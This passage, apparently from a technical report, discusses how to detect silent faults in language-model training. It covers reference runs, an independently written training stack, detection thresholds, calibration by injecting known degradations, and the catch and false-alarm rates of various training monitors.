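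A reference run can reveal a fault only if it differs from the production run in the faulty part. Using different machines is enough for a hardware fault. It helps little with a software fault, which is why comparing CPU and GPU results missed nearly all of the silent PyTorch bugs mentioned earlier. An archived version of the software can reveal a fault introduced after it was archived. SmolLM2's old checkpoints served this purpose for SmolLM3, although nobody had kept them for that reason. If the fault may be older than every archived version, the developer needs code from a different origin.

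Sometimes a reference run is free of an error only by luck. The loss-kernel error in Celerity occurred only at certain microbatch sizes, and the smaller model's run happened not to have it. If both runs had used an affected size from the first step, their curves might have matched.

Two training frameworks that rely on the same library can inherit the same fault, so a second framework isn't necessarily a different origin. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 27 were in the frameworks' dependencies, mostly in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM or in the code that connects new models to it. In one case, two frameworks left the same table of weights out of the finished model.

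New model designs make this worse, because a new layer may at first have only one implementation. Wen and colleagues had no independent reference for the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so their step check neither passes nor fails them. They recorded how the framework's other settings compare with its standard recipe, but didn't count agreement as a pass because all the settings share the code under test.

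### An independent stack

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, made the most thorough attempt to avoid relying on a single training framework. They fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a framework they wrote from scratch in another programming language. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

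Before training, both stacks gave the same held-out loss to six decimal places. Over 42 evaluations during the run, their losses differed by 0.134 percent on average and 0.316 percent at most. Neither stack was consistently better, and the sign of the difference changed 12 times.

The final losses were 2.1668 for PyTorch and 2.1635 for numbat, a gap of 0.15 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a gap of that size is equivalent to losing about 10 percent of the compute. Tran and Dang used one seed throughout, so the gap could come from the software or from luck. Their other results suggest that much of it is luck. Two more versions, which used numbat's arithmetic with separately written training loops, finished at 2.1649 and 2.1652. Implementations with the same arithmetic therefore differed by up to 0.0017 nats, about half the gap between PyTorch and numbat.

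If stacks do differ systematically, the threshold rises. Let b be the standard deviation of the offset between two correct stacks. With one production run and m shadow runs on the other stack, the minimum detectable difference becomes

2.49 × √(s²(1 + 1/m) + b²)

More shadow runs don't reduce b. With s = 0.001 and three shadow runs, raising b from 0 to 0.002 doubles the threshold from 0.0029 to 0.0057 nats, which is equivalent to about 18 percent of the compute.

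The developer could measure the offset on small models and subtract it. But if the production stack has been faulty all along, the measured offset includes the fault, and subtracting it hides the fault. The developer has to explain the offset, for example by comparing single steps, before treating it as harmless.

Comparing the two pipelines exposed 17 faults, five of which weren't silent because they had stopped the program. The most damaging fault was a formatting error. One pipeline put the conversations in a generic format instead of the model's usual one, which raised the loss by 0.15 nats while the training metrics looked healthy. By contrast, correcting two arithmetic faults changed the loss by only 0.0003 nats. The comparison revealed the formatting error because the pipelines formatted the text differently, and would have missed it if both had used the same wrong format.

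Tran and Dang caution against simply counting implementations. Their programs in six languages all called numbat's arithmetic code, which they describe as one test of the arithmetic and six tests of everything else. Those six tests still found faults, four of which appeared only in languages that manage memory or schedule work differently. In the Go version, the memory manager couldn't detect how much GPU memory the program was holding, and training was 2.6 times slower by the 20th update, although the losses were identical.

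They also mention a 1986 experiment in which separately written programs tended to make mistakes in the same places. Independent authors can misread the same instruction.

Running the second stack took about as much compute as running the first, and writing it took additional work. Several of the faults were in numbat or its interfaces, so a new stack needs debugging before it can serve as a reference. The evidence comes from one small model on a single GPU, and a stack that can train a frontier model on thousands of GPUs would be far more work to build. For most developers, a realistic compromise is an independent stack for small models only. The quickest parts of the comparison, checking the untrained model's loss and the exact tokens for a few examples, take minutes and need no training.

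### Calibration by injecting faults

The formulas give the power of a single test under ideal assumptions, but a real monitoring system also depends on people, dashboards and rules for when to act. A developer can find out what the whole system catches by introducing known degradations into small test models that nobody will use and counting the alarms.

The easiest degradation to interpret is a run deliberately stopped early, with its schedule shortened to match, because the reduction in compute is known exactly. The developer sets the alarm rule in advance and mixes these runs with healthy ones. Whoever reads the records shouldn't know which run is which. Repeating this with compute reductions of 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent shows how large a reduction has to be before the monitoring detects it.

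A small number of shadow runs gives wide margins of error. If the monitoring catches 16 of 20 degraded runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate is 56 to 94 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent takes 59 healthy runs with no alarms. If each run used 10^20 operations, all 79 would use about 1.3 percent of the production run's compute.

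Xia and colleagues tested part of this by injecting simulated hardware errors into two small models and counting how many their detector caught. When an error corrupted ten values, the detector caught 43 percent in one model and 41 percent in the other. The rates rose to 84 and 69 percent with 1,000 corrupted values, and to 86 and 78 percent with 100,000. Healthy training produced one false alarm in 1,628 steps. At that rate, the example run of 590,000 steps would produce about 360 false alarms. This is tolerable because each one only makes the software repeat a step, but it would be impractical if an engineer had to investigate each time.

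Altenbernd and colleagues started a fault at step 500 of a 1,000-step run and kept it active for one to nine steps. Ten healthy runs ended at 4.30, with a spread of 0.006. The average was 4.30 with a one-step fault, 4.31 with three steps, 4.32 with five and 4.35 with nine.

If the spread is a standard deviation, the one-against-many formula with ten baselines gives a threshold of 0.016 nats. A single run with the three-step fault would then set off the alarm about half the time, and one with the five-step fault about nine times in ten. (The published losses have only two decimals, so these chances are rough.)

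*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a deliberate degradation. It branched a 600-million-parameter model from a shared checkpoint and gave some branches duplicated data, too high a learning rate or text from a different domain. A monitor tracked how many independent dimensions the model's internal activations used, and it raised an alarm within 10 to 60 steps in every case. A conventional version, which looks for changes in only one direction, never detected the duplicated data.

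But the monitor also raised a false alarm on the healthy branch in all three rounds of the test, after 140 steps or more, even though its thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations wide. Those standard deviations measured fluctuations within one run, while healthy runs with different seeds settled at slightly different levels, so a threshold for comparing runs has to be based on the differences between runs.

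Monitors also do poorly on failures that nobody planted. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested several on 100 failed and 200 healthy runs and allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. Language models that received the full available context caught 22 to 36 percent of the failures, compared with about 20 percent for an alarm that went off at random in a fifth of all runs. The models cited the run's configuration as a reason for 77 percent of their false alarms but only 50 percent of their correct early ones. For the correct ones, they more often cited the shape of the loss curve and the gradient norm.

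A false alarm can itself do damage. In Tran and Dang's study, an automatic rule stopped the numbat run at update 8,912 of 10,536 because of a single noisy batch. The checkpoint didn't include the optimizer's running averages, so the resumed run had a break in its curve.

None of these experiments planted a small, lasting loss of compute in a pretraining run and counted how often a team reading the usual records noticed it. Their catch rates apply only to the kinds of fault they tested. Gwardys's pre-training checker, for instance, did far better on inserted bugs than on real silent errors. The same study shows a good way to measure false alarms too, which is to run the checker on both the faulty program and the repaired one. In its tests on two other real bugs, the checker flagged both faulty programs and neither repaired one.
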